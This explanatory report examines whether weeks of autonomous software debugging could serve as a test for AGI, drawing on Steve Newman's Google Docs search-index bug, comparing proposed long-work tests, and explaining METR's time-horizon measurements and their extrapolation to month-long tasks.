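# Weeks of Autonomous Software Debugging and Deployment as a Test for Artificial General Intelligence

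## Background: AGI, software agents and a bug that took months

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with roughly the range of mental abilities of a capable person. Researchers don't agree on an exact definition or a test. Many of the tests in use give a system questions or short tasks and count the right answers. Some writers propose instead giving the system a real piece of software work that would take a skilled engineer days, weeks or months, leaving it alone, and seeing whether the work gets done. This report calls that a sustained-work criterion. The job might be to trace a fault in a large program, asking colleagues for help where necessary, and then deploy a change that stops the harm.

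### The search index that cost six times too much

Software engineer Steve Newman has described a job of this kind from his own career. In 2005 he and two colleagues built Writely, a word processor that ran in a web browser. Google bought it in 2006, as Software Engineering Daily's *High Volume Logging with Steve Newman* recounts, and Newman stayed for four years while it grew into Google Docs. His Second Thoughts essay *I’m a Senior Software Engineer*, written when GPT-4 was the most advanced publicly available model, describes what happened when his team added a new search function to the product.

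The team was building a file system for Google Drive, Docs, Sheets, Slides and Photos to share. Its search engine came from the developers of Bigtable, Google's in-house database. A search engine looks words up in an index, a prepared list of which documents contain which words, so that it doesn't have to read every document for each search. Web search uses one index for everybody because everybody searches the same web, while e-mail search can use a private index for each user. Shared documents fall in between, since the files one person may open partly overlap with those another may open.

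Newman's team measured the overlap and found that the average document had only 1.1 readers. They therefore gave every user a private index and copied each shared document into the index of everyone with access. Dropbox's engineers, who faced the same problem with their search engine *Firefly*, noted that dividing an index by user makes a shared file appear in it several times. At 1.1 readers per document, the duplication looked minor, since an edit to a 1,000-word document would produce about 1,100 index entries instead of 1,000.

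When the team switched the system on, the Bigtable servers collapsed under the load. Building the index took about six times the computing power the team had projected, far more than the server budget allowed. The problem threatened to delay the whole launch, and its cause took months to find.

The engineers guessed that people might be editing their documents more often than assumed, that the 1.1 figure might be wrong, that the Bigtable servers might be less efficient than the team had modeled, or that a bug might be making the software reindex unchanged documents. Often they lacked the data to test a guess, so they changed the code to record more, waited a week or two for the new version to reach the production servers (the machines that serve real users), and looked at the results, "only to find out that our guess was wrong", before trying another. They also consulted the Bigtable team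 to check that they understood how the index performed.

The answer lay in a few hundred files out of hundreds of millions. Newman explains it with an invented example, a sign-up sheet for the company picnic. Everyone at Google has access to the sheet, thousands of people edit it, and because it lists everyone who is coming it runs to thousands of words. Each edit sends each word to the index of each reader. With a round thousand for every quantity, the sum is:

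1,000 readers × 1,000 edits × 1,000 words = 1,000,000,000 index entries

A thousand edits to an ordinary document of the same length, with its 1.1 readers, produce 1.1 million.

Some made-up figures show why the problem did not show up in the average number of readers per file. Suppose the system held 200 million files, of which 300 had 1,000 readers each. Those 300 files add only 0.0015 to the average, which stays at 1.1. But if each is edited a thousand times, as the picnic sheet was, together they generate 300 billion index entries. If all the other files generate 60 billion in the same period, from about 55 million ordinary edits, the total is 360 billion, six times the forecast based on ordinary files. Each file's load depends on its readers multiplied by its edits multiplied by its words. Multiplying the three averages gives the right total only if these quantities vary independently,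 but on a sign-up sheet they rise together, because each new participant adds edits and words.

### Symptoms, causes and repairs

Engineers distinguish a symptom, the observed failure, from its root cause, the fault that explains it. Here the symptom was overloaded servers. The root cause was a design that copied every edit into every reader's index, based on an assumption about sharing that held for nearly all files but failed badly for a few hundred. A mitigation is a change that stops or limits the harm, whether or not it repairs the root cause. Newman's published account ends with the diagnosis and does not describe what the team changed or how they deployed it. One possible mitigation would have been to index the few hundred files once an hour instead of after every edit, which would have relieved the servers without changing the design.

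Google Docs also had a shorter failure one Wednesday in September 2011, when most users lost access to their documents for an hour. According to Google's *What Happened Wednesday* (2011), engineers had released a change meant to improve real-time collaboration, which exposed a bug that appeared only under heavy use. Whenever somebody modifies a document, certain machines look up which servers need an update. These machines failed to free their memory properly after each lookup, ran out of it and restarted. The inaccessible documents were the symptom, and the memory bug was the root cause. Withdrawing the change would count as a mitigation, because it would restore access to the documents but leave the bug in the code.

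When the evidence is not enough to explain such a bug, Newman writes, an engineer has to think of more data to gather. The engineer can step through the program in a debugger, which pauses it so that its state can be inspected, add logging code that records what the program does, or ask a user which steps set off the problem. A debugger would probably have helped little with the search index, because on Newman's account each write to the index did what the designers intended and the trouble appeared only in the totals.

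In Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones*, where he proposes some tests of his own, Newman notes that bar exam questions refer only to information in the booklet. By contrast, his team at Google had no record of the decisive fact, which files were producing the load, until somebody thought to look for it and wrote code to collect it. Answers took a week or two to arrive, so a poor guess wasted time, and the team had to keep track over months of what it had already ruled out. Another team had some of the knowledge it needed. The measurements had to come from production servers because real users' behaviour produced the fault.

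Newman saw no way even to pose the problem to GPT-4 because, he said, "None of that fits into a chat session." Systems that can run commands and wait for results have since removed part of that obstacle. In a forum discussion, under the name snewman, he also suggested that debugging complex code might be "AGI-complete", meaning that only a general intelligence could do it well. The index story is not enough to support that claim. It is one engineer's recollection of one case, told years later to make a point about what AI lacked, and it doesn't show how much software work is similar.

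### What people mean by AGI

Newman describes AGI as "a computer that can do basically anything a person can". Bergmann and Downie (*What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, IBM website, 2024) similarly define it as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities across any task, and add that academics have not agreed on what would qualify.

In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains that the term AGI caught on in the late 1990s and early 2000s among computer scientists who felt that their field had narrowed to single tasks such as chess. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, remembers it as a pejorative that dismissed everybody else's research. Part of the trouble, then, is that AGI named an ambition from the start, and people could use the term without specifying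 what would count as achieving it.

The scope of the term has also shifted. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted a machine that would read Shakespeare and grease a car. In the "coffee test", often credited to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a machine must enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. Mitchell says that as robots continued to struggle with physical objects, common definitions of AGI narrowed to what a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. Software debugging fits this narrower definition, which is one reason a test built on software work can look like a test of AGI.

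Even within that scope, people want to measure different things. OpenAI's charter uses an economic standard, describing AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed grading systems by how well they perform, from "emerging" to "superhuman", and by whether they are narrow or general. Scientific American points out that the researchers did not specify which tasks to use, or how many a system must master to count as general. A sustained-work criterion is one way to fill that gap, since it specifies a task.

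Some psychologists reject the concept of general intelligence. Alison Gopnik of the University of California, Berkeley, argues that it doesn't exist in machines or people, because different problems require different abilities, which can trade off against each other. Young children, for example, learn quickly and flexibly but are poor long-term planners. If she is right, success at a months-long debugging job shows only that a system is good at such jobs, and perhaps at work that requires the same abilities.

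People who define AGI differently can draw different conclusions from the same evidence. The forum essay *AGI is Here* claims that AI has already reached AGI, partly because its author can delegate more coding to current models than to a junior engineer. Someone who defines AGI by the coffee test could accept every observation in the essay and still reject that conclusion.

### Agents, harnesses and test batteries

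A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It has no memory between calls and cannot run programs. An agent is a language model that acts in a loop, where it issues a command, reads the result and decides what to do next. The harness is the software around the model that executes the commands and supplies tools, memory and instructions. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) gives the formula "Agent = Model + Harness" and warns that usage has not settled. Some developers reserve "scaffold" for the instructions and tool descriptions, and "harness" for the loop that runs the model.

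*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, from the AI company Anthropic, notes that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the harness together. An agent that fails at a month of debugging may have a weak model, or a capable model in a harness that loses track of the work.

A model can lose track during long work because it can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. GPT-4's reportedly held about 25,000 words, less than a person reads in two hours, and Newman compared the models of that time to an employee who is always on the first day of the job. A harness can work around the limit by condensing the record of earlier steps, which developers call compaction, or by starting the model afresh with handover notes. Engineers at Anthropic found that compaction alone was not enough for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on long tasks and that fresh starts became essential,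 although they added computation and delay. The notes then have to contain everything the next agent needs. In the search for the index fault, that would have included every guess the data had already ruled out, and omitting one could have added another two weeks to the work.

A static test battery, which needs a much simpler setup, is a fixed set of questions or short tasks. Examiners score the responses against known answers and combine the scores into a total or a profile of abilities. The simplest items are what Anthropic calls single-turn evaluations, which consist of a prompt, a response and a grading rule. Such tests are easy to repeat, and every system faces the same questions. Mitchell objects that exams written for people, such as the SAT or the bar exam, fail to separate a system that regurgitates its training data from one that learns flexibly. A high score on such an exam is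 decent evidence of a person's other abilities, but it may not be decent evidence of a machine's.

### Task length, running time and calendar time

A phrase like "weeks of autonomous work" is ambiguous because it can refer to how hard the job is, how long the machine runs, or the dates on which the job begins and ends.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures a task's difficulty by its length, which is the time a skilled person needs to complete it. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which it is expected to succeed at a stated rate, usually half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a two-hour task as best understood as one that a competent newcomer to the project, such as a freelance contractor, could finish in two hours.

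METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, largely because they often write the code in one go and have less to look up. In METR (2026), a note on the time horizon's limitations, one of the measure's main authors stresses that it does not measure how long an AI can work independently. An agent could run for a month on a job that an engineer would finish in two days, and it would still count as a two-day task.

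Calendar time is elapsed time, including all the waiting. For example, METR's evaluation of one model takes about 1,000 runs, which in theory should finish in roughly a day, but equipment failures, restarts and human checks stretch the process to at least one or two weeks. Teamwork can have the opposite effect, making calendar time shorter than the total working time. In Second Thoughts' *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks*, Newman counts the first version of Writely as one person-year of work, although three people finished it in about four months.

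For the search index, suppose the team recorded new data five times and waited a week or two each time. The waiting alone would have taken five to ten weeks, even for an agent that did all the thinking in an afternoon, unless it could test several guesses in one release. A long calendar time is therefore weak evidence that a task is hard, though it does test whether an agent can return to a problem after a break without losing track of its progress.

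Task length is also an incomplete measure at this scale, because METR's tasks are self-contained, while most jobs that take people months involve collaboration. METR's typical long task is the repeated debugging of a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they already tried, which is close to Newman's case. But would an agent with a three-year time horizon be able to replace a person who gets regular feedback from a manager, or one who works entirely alone? METR's author writes that this question has no right answer, because none of METR's tasks involve a back-and-forth with a human.

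## Who has proposed long work as a test for AGI

In 2005, well before today's language models existed, Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, proposed testing machines on paid work. His "employment test" would replace the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. Most later proposals add a length of time, from several days to a year, but they don't all use it to measure the same thing. Andrew Ng and Benjamin Mann use it for how long the AI would spend in a job, Steve Newman and Richard Ngo for how long the work would take a person, and OpenAI, in a scale it showed its staff in 2024, for how long the AI can keep working.

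### Putting an AI in a job

To pass Nilsson's test, "AI programs must be able to perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans", as quoted from his paper in Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis*. Researchers could track progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines do acceptably. Nilsson took his examples from a list of job classifications, including computer programmer, paralegal, roofer's helper and marriage counselor. He expected some colleagues to object that nobody would ever automate all of these jobs, and replied that humans do all of them.

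He later relaxed the condition to require only that a machine be able to automate a job, whether or not anyone used it to do so. He reasoned that many of today's jobs will probably disappear, as making buggy whips did. *What is AGI?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), adopts the employment test as a working definition of AGI. It ranks the test as apparently the hardest of four, above a 30-minute conversation with judges, the coffee test, and a test in which a robot enrolls at a university and earns a degree.

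Nilsson's test has no fixed length. A programmer's job can last for years, so an examiner has to decide how much of it to watch. MIRI suggests drawing up a standard list of economically important jobs and setting a vocational exam for each, like the written and driving exams for a commercial truck license. That would make the test practical but also bring it close to a static battery of tests. An hour-long exam can cover much of what a truck driver does all day, but it can't show whether a programmer would find a fault that takes two months to trace. MIRI also concedes that the exams would be a bit unfair, since probably no single person could pass them for a long list of jobs.

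Benjamin Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, described an "economic Turing test" on Lenny's Podcast in July 2025. He says he didn't invent it. An employer contracts an agent, which may be a person or a machine, "for a month or three months on a particular job" (*Anthropic's Benjamin Mann*, 2025). If the employer decides to hire the agent and it turns out to be a machine, the machine passes the test for that role.

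Mann extends the test from one role to the whole economy by using a "market basket" of many jobs, like the basket statisticians use to measure inflation. He would weight the jobs by money and look for an AI that passes for about half of the total. If the jobs in a hypothetical basket paid $100 billion a year, and software engineers received $8 billion of it, an AI that passed only as a software engineer would score 8%, well short of half, however good its engineering was. Mann adds that the exact thresholds don't matter much.

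In January 2026, the computer scientist Andrew Ng proposed a shorter trial, the "Turing-AGI Test," in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (Ng, 2026). The test subject, either an AI or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access and ordinary software such as a web browser and Zoom. A judge designs a work experience lasting several days and doesn't reveal it in advance. Ng's example is training as a call center operator and then taking calls, with feedback throughout. The AI passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

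Ng wants the judge to choose the tasks freely because AI teams tune their models, at least indirectly, to published test sets, and because a fixed set covers only a narrow part of intelligence. Keeping the tasks secret works well against tuning but does less for breadth, since a few days of call center work also cover only a narrow part of intelligence. To test generality, a judge would need to assign several unrelated jobs, and Ng doesn't specify how many.

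Neither trial necessarily includes a long task. An operator who works for three days might take 150 calls of a few minutes each. The operator must remember the training and respond to feedback, but can forget each call once it ends. A programmer's month-long contract could consist of forty small repairs that take half a day each. An AI that did them all well would be worth hiring, but the employer still wouldn't know whether it could spend the whole month on one problem like the search index. To find out, the employer or judge would have to choose a job that includes such a problem.

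Another difference is that price can affect the result of Mann's test but not Ng's. Mann's employer has money at stake, which is a good reason to judge carefully, but many employers would hire a mediocre worker who costs almost nothing. Ng compares the AI's work directly with a skilled person's.

### Giving an AI work that takes a person a month

One of the milestones Newman listed in Second Thoughts in 2023 is to "independently tackle a software project that takes a skilled programmer [x] hours". He called it a sliding scale, with points at one hour, eight hours and one month.

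He expected longer projects to require additional abilities. Coding assistants in 2023 could already do the kind of coding a programmer finishes in a few minutes. He thought a one-hour task would require them to be much better at trying an approach, looking at the result and revising the approach. Longer tasks would start to require long-term memory and, depending on the task, creative insight and reliable reasoning. He therefore excluded jobs that are long only because they contain many unrelated details, such as correcting every spelling mistake in the comments of a large program. This rule would also exclude the month of forty small repairs.

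Such a test is expensive to set up. Measuring how long a one-month task takes requires paying a programmer for a month to get a single data point. Twenty tasks with three programmers on each would take 60 person-months, or five years of one person's work, before any AI had started. Newman also warned that solutions might leak into the training data of later models as soon as anyone published the tasks.

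The sliding scale lacks a success rate, but Newman supplied one later that year in a forum discussion with Daniel Kokotajlo, who then worked at OpenAI. They disagreed about how soon AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Kokotajlo's median forecast was 2027. Newman doubted it, using the example of a software project that takes a reasonably skilled engineer a week. He argued that such a project requires long-term memory and the ability to explore and revise, and that language models of the time had neither. Kokotajlo asked for a prediction they could bet on.

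Writing as snewman, Newman proposed two tests. In the first, a coding assistant has to finish 80% of real tasks of a certain length without help. The length, X, is the time a capable engineer would need for the task. In the second, the assistant has to operate usefully by itself for X amount of time, by which he meant that it is often productive to assign it a task and let it run that long before checking on it. He did not specify X in either test.

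Newman preferred the first version because it seemed less ambiguous. He chose 80% as a compromise, because an erratic AI could pass a much lower threshold with a few lucky successes, while a threshold close to 100% would probably require superhuman performance. The engineer in his comparison already knows the subject and the program, whereas METR's is a newcomer. A fault that takes the team's own engineer one week might take the newcomer three, in which case it would count as a one-week task in Newman's bet and a three-week task for METR.

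The second version, unlike the first, can favor slow agents. An agent that takes a week to do a job could win the bet for a longer X than one that finishes the same job in three hours. The pass mark is also vague, because "often productive" depends on how patient the user is and what the computing time costs.

Ngo, who also worked at OpenAI, had already extended the idea beyond software. Ngo (2023), in *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, uses the name "t-AGI" for a system that outperforms most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each one. AGI then becomes a matter of degree, and t can take any value:

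- A one-day AGI would beat experts at work such as developing new apps, negotiating business deals, running scientific experiments and reviewing scientific papers.
- A one-month AGI would do better at carrying out medium-term plans such as founding a startup, supervising large projects, making new scientific discoveries and writing large software applications such as an operating system.
- A one-year AGI would beat humans at "basically everything". Some projects take people longer, but Ngo thinks that one can almost always divide them into parts that don't require knowledge of the whole.

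Ngo compares what an AI can do in any amount of time with what people can do in time t, so t is a task length in the same sense as METR's. He expected longer tasks to be harder because people themselves struggle to stay coherent over long periods, models stray further from the situations in their training data the longer they work, and training on long tasks takes more computation and more real time. In 2023 he rated existing systems as one-second AGIs that were close to becoming one-minute AGIs.

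Ngo's definition requires an AI to beat most experts at most tasks, so an AI could qualify as a one-month AGI while losing to human engineers at every month-long debugging job. Being able to debug anything would not be enough to qualify. Ngo does not name a judge or a standard list of tasks, and testing the one-month claim would mean paying experts in many fields for a month at a time.

The researcher Steven Byrnes, commenting on Ngo's post, questioned whether time is the right measure. He wrote that summarizing a 10,000-page book takes a person about a month, and that AI might soon be able to do it. He had also spent a month or two working out how a new kind of lidar, a laser-based distance sensor, would behave. Nothing closely equivalent existed on the internet, so he had to develop his own concepts. In 2023 Byrnes thought language models would not be able to do this kind of work without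 new algorithms. He expected the same division within programming, between tasks that resemble something already online and unusual ones that would puzzle even a very well-read person for weeks.

Ngo replied that he did not expect AI to master all one-month tasks at once, only that it would master them closer together in time than people would otherwise expect. He also argued that an expert who spent a month on a book would write a much richer summary than the passable one an AI might soon produce. He and Byrnes disagree about how far success on one month-long task predicts success on another. The search-index fault resembles Byrnes's lidar example more than his book example, because the team had to use its own measurements to work out how an unfamiliar system behaved. If Byrnes is right, a test of long but familiar projects would give an employer little evidence about how well an AI would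 handle a fault like that.

### Letting an AI run for days

OpenAI's scale has five levels, called Chatbots, Reasoners, Agents, Innovators and Organizations. The company showed it to employees on 9 July 2024 and, according to PYMNTS, placed itself at Level 1, close to Level 2. Metz and Ghaffary (2024) reported in Bloomberg that Level 3, Agents, refers to systems that can spend several days taking actions on a user's behalf. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) reproduces a list from an OpenAI document that describes this level only as "systems that can take actions", without a duration.

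The description gives a duration of several days but no task, success rate or judge. An agent that spent three days watching for cheap flights would fit it, and so would one that spent three days repairing a database. OpenAI's leaders regarded the scale as a work in progress, and it reads more like a set of names for stages than a test anyone could run.

Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm, went further at the start of 2026 and announced that AGI had arrived. The firm's *2026* defines AGI as "the ability to figure things out" and argues that "long-horizon agents are functionally AGI", with coding agents as the first example. It says that generally intelligent people can work alone for hours, correcting their mistakes and deciding what to do next, and that some agents can now do the same.

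The firm's main illustration is a recruiting job. A founder asks an agent to find someone to run developer relations. The agent searches job titles, finds them uninformative, switches to conference talks, compares the speakers with their social media accounts, rules out two of the last three candidates and drafts an e-mail to the third. It finishes in 31 minutes. Like debugging, the search involves forming guesses and abandoning the bad ones. However, the essay does not report whether the candidate was any good, so a reader can't tell whether the agent figured out the right answer.

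Sequoia estimated that agents at that time could probably work reliably for about 30 minutes. A working month of 160 hours is 320 times as long. Assuming that METR's time horizon doubles about every seven months, the firm expects agents to reliably complete tasks that take an expert a full day by 2028 and a full year by 2034. A month's work would fall somewhere between those dates. Sequoia can call today's agents AGI only because it requires far less than the other proposals do.

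Sequoia also has a financial interest in the claim. "We are investors", the firm writes, and it offers a functional definition while disclaiming any authority to propose a technical one. The essay ends with advice to startup founders on building and selling products made from agents' work. A firm that invests in such companies benefits when their customers believe the claim, though this doesn't make the claim false.

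The essay also suggests a test for AGI, whether one can hire an agent, and credits the idea to the investor Sarah Guo. Mann had discussed economic Turing tests on Guo's podcast in June 2025, according to the listing for No Priors' *Will we have Superintelligence by 2028?* (2025). Sequoia also thanks Mann for reviewing a draft of the essay. The two hiring tests are therefore better read as one idea shared among people who know each other than as independent support for it.

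Duration can also serve as a minimum requirement. According to the notes to the forecasting question *In what year will we have AGI*, an AI that passes the question's main test but can't stay coherent for more than a couple of hours would not be AGI in the spirit of the question. The notes also exclude an AI that is both slower and more expensive than a human worker, a condition that Newman and Ngo leave out.

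### Definitions, milestones and a comparison

Some of these proposals are meant to settle whether AGI exists. Nilsson equated human-level AI with the ability to do the jobs people do, and Ng presents his test as a way to check companies' claims. Ng defines AGI as AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, so passing his test would be evidence of AGI but would not show everything his definition requires. He would welcome a contest that every system failed, because it would reduce the hype.

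Newman doubted that any single test could decide whether machines think, and he meant his milestones to be early signs of real effects on the economy and society. His essay *Beyond the Turing Test* replaces "can it think" with "can it hold down a job?" On this view, an AI that finished a month-long project would have abilities that earlier systems lacked, but people could still disagree about whether to call it AGI. OpenAI's third level is also an intermediate stage. Fortune (2024) pointed out that the five levels never mention AGI, so it is unclear whether the company would claim AGI at Level 4, at Level 5 or later.

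Mann told his interviewer that he tends to avoid the term AGI and prefers "transformative AI", which he ties to change in society and the economy. Yet the podcast's page, Lenny's Newsletter's *Anthropic co-founder on quitting OpenAI, AGI predictions, $100M talent wars, 20% unemployment*, advertises his test as a way of "knowing when we've achieved AGI". The two terms differ, because an AI could transform the economy by doing half of all paid work and still be unable to do the other half. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, was also interested in economic effects when he proposed testing whether an AI could make $1 million. His *My new Turing test would see if AI can make 1 million* (2023) looks ahead to an AI that sells, manufactures, hires and plans for a company while a small team of human managers checks its work.

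The table sets the main proposals side by side. A "trial" is the period for which somebody employs or observes the AI.

| Proposal | Time required | Judge | Pass mark | Offered as | Place of diagnosis, questions to people and deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment test, as quoted by Foresight Institute | None | Not named | Acceptable performance of the jobs people do | Definition of human-level AI | Only where a job involves them |
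| Sliding scale in Second Thoughts | Task length of one hour to one month | Not named | Independent completion, with no success rate | Milestone | Planning and revision required, the rest optional |
| First bet offered by snewman | Task length X | Not named | 80% of real tasks | Prediction target | Depends on the mix of real tasks |
| Second bet offered by snewman | Running time X | In effect, the user | Often productive to leave it alone | Prediction target | None specified |
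| t-AGI, from Ngo | Task length t, with examples from one second to one year | Not named | Beats most experts on most cognitive tasks | Definition by degrees | None individually required |
| OpenAI's Level 3, as reported by Metz and Ghaffary | Running time of several days | Not named | None given | Stage on the way to AGI | None specified |
| Economic Turing test, in *Anthropic’s Benjamin Mann* | Trial of one or three months | Employer | Decision to hire, then about half of jobs weighted by money | Test for transformative AI | Depends on the role |
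| Turing-AGI Test, from Ng | Trial of several days | Person who designs the work | As good as a skilled human | Test for AGI | Feedback from people included, the rest up to the judge |
| Long-running agents, from Sequoia Capital | No minimum | Whoever hires the agent | Can "figure things out" | Functional definition | Testing guesses required, the rest optional |

### Which parts of the debugging job they cover

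None of the proposals in the table combines tracing a fault for weeks, using a debugger, questioning colleagues and deploying a mitigation in one test. Newman's one-month project comes closest in length and difficulty. It must be complex software work that involves planning and revision, but it could be building a new program, with no mysterious fault to trace. An AI could also pass without speaking to anybody or having its code reach a real user.

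Another of Newman's milestones in Second Thoughts covers more of the steps. Many open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to, publish lists of problems and requested improvements. An AI would choose an item, study the documentation and code, make a plan, write and test a change, and submit it with a covering note. If the item is a bug, the AI would also have to diagnose it. Items range from typos to work that would take experts several years, and Newman would measure the percentage that the AI resolves. The milestone ends when the project has the change, so it doesn't include installing the new version on running machines or checking whether the problem is gone.

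Ng's and Mann's tests allow more interaction with other people. Ng's test subject has Zoom and gets feedback during the work, so a judge could easily add a colleague who has information the AI needs but shares it only if asked. In Mann's test, the amount of interaction depends on the contract. A site reliability engineer, who keeps running services working, has to diagnose failures, consult other teams and release mitigations, and an employer would notice within one to three months if a new hire couldn't do this. Sequoia asserts in its essay that the startup Traversal's agents already work as site reliability engineers, but offers no evidence.

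None of the descriptions includes debugger use, and there is a case for leaving it out. An engineer can also find a fault by reading logs, and a test that required a debugger would reward the method rather than the result. The examiner could instead choose some faults that are very hard to find without a debugger and let the AI pick its own tools.

One of Newman's less developed ideas was a test in which an AI would work with people on a collaborative project for weeks, months or years, following their discussions and remembering what they had decided. He recognized that nobody can run a six-month collaboration every time a new model needs testing.

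## How the length of a task is measured

Months-long tests are expensive, so METR gives agents many shorter tasks and estimates each agent's time horizon from the task length at which it begins to fail. Any statement about weeks or months of work therefore depends on how METR measured the shorter tasks and how far one can extrapolate the resulting curve.

### Timing people and fitting a curve

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks. Sixty-six were single steps of up to 30 seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 took people between one minute and 30 hours, and seven were eight-hour problems in machine learning research. One nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and one eight-hour task is to make a program for testing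 stock trades run about 30 times faster.

The researchers first timed skilled professionals, who had about five years' experience on average, on more than 800 attempts at the tasks. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. For two people, this is the square root of their times multiplied together, so if one engineer needs two hours and another needs eight, the task counts as four hours long. The researchers had no timings for 21 tasks and estimated those lengths themselves.

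These lengths could be wrong in either direction. Only 286 of the 558 attempts at the longer tasks succeeded, and failures don't count toward a task's length, so some hard tasks may look shorter than they are. METR thinks it probably overestimates the lengths, because the people it hires know less about a task than someone who does such work every day. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long on a few of METR's own code changes as the people who maintained the code.

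Next, each agent attempts each task several times, and METR records every run as a success or a failure. If a task has a graded score, the agent has to match a human result to succeed.

Finally, the researchers fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The fitting procedure finds the h and β that best match each agent's results. With natural logarithms, the formula can also be written in terms of odds:

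p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β

When t equals h, the agent succeeds half the time. Suppose an agent has a horizon of 60 minutes and β is 1. On a 15-minute task, its odds of success are four to one, a success rate of 80%, so its 80% horizon is 15 minutes. On a four-hour task, its odds are one to four, a success rate of 20%. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β between about 0.8 and 1.

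The time a person needs for a task can predict how hard it is for a machine because, as METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains, agents often struggle more with stringing many actions together than with any single step. In the 2025 data, the logarithm of human time accounted for about 83% of the variation in average success rates. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's later data, also finds that human time tracks difficulty for AI well overall, although the relationship has a kink between 2 and 30 minutes.

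Like Newman, METR doesn't treat work as long merely because there is a lot of it. It counts a thousand one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could do them in parallel.

### From two seconds to a week

The oldest model in the series, GPT-2 from 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled every 207 days up to early 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

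In January 2026, METR (2026) released a larger set of 228 tasks called Time Horizon 1.1. The estimated doubling time for horizons since 2019 was 196 days, a little over six months, which METR rounds to seven. It was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. In March, METR corrected a statistical error that had inflated some recent horizons.

By then the tasks were becoming too easy, and METR (2026) called the new suite "nearly saturated" in its February progress report. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. To estimate a horizon, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than it, including many that the agent fails. Only 31 of the 228 tasks took people eight hours or more, and only five took more than 16.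 Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, adds in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the human times for the long tasks are more often guessed than measured.

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. In June it gave three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol and considered none of them robust.

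On 20 November 2026, METR published results from a new task suite in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the suite adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer, and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

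The one-week figure is less certain than the earlier ones because it comes from press accounts and, as Faisal notes, most human times in the new suite are estimates. METR can now measure longer tasks partly because it has stopped timing people on many of them, although its method was built on such timing. If its staff estimated twice the true time for the long tasks, an apparent 40-hour horizon might really be closer to 20.

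| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | Kwa and colleagues |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | Lee |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | Lee |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 3 hours | Lee |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About 5 hours | Cotra |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours (5 to 66) | Lee |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | Early 2026 | At least 16 hours | METR |
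| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a work week, on the new suite | Faisal |

In January 2026 Cotra forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. By March she considered her forecasts for software much too conservative. If a work week means 40 hours, the November figure is already at the upper end of her January range.

### What a 16-hour horizon implies for a month's work

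A 16-hour horizon describes even odds on a two-day job. To say anything about a month, one has to assume how success falls as tasks get longer. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple rule in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). Suppose a task is a chain of steps, and a serious mistake at any step ruins the whole. If the risk of such a mistake is the same for every minute of the task, measured in human time, success declines like the number of atoms in a radioactive sample:

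success = 2^(−t/h)

The horizon h is then a half-life. An agent with a 16-hour horizon succeeds at half of 16-hour tasks, a quarter of 32-hour tasks and an eighth of 48-hour tasks. Its chance of completing a task that takes a 40-hour week is 2^(−2.5), or about 18%. For a task that takes a month of 167 working hours, the chance is 2^(−10.4), or about 0.07%, roughly one success in 1,400 attempts. An agent with a 40-hour horizon would have a 5.5% chance of completing the month-long task.

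The agent would need a horizon of about 519 hours to have an 80% chance of completing the month, because 2^(−167/519) is 0.8. Reaching that horizon from 16 hours takes five doublings. The table converts the gap into dates, starting either from 16 hours in May 2026, when METR added the Mythos figure, or from 40 hours in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

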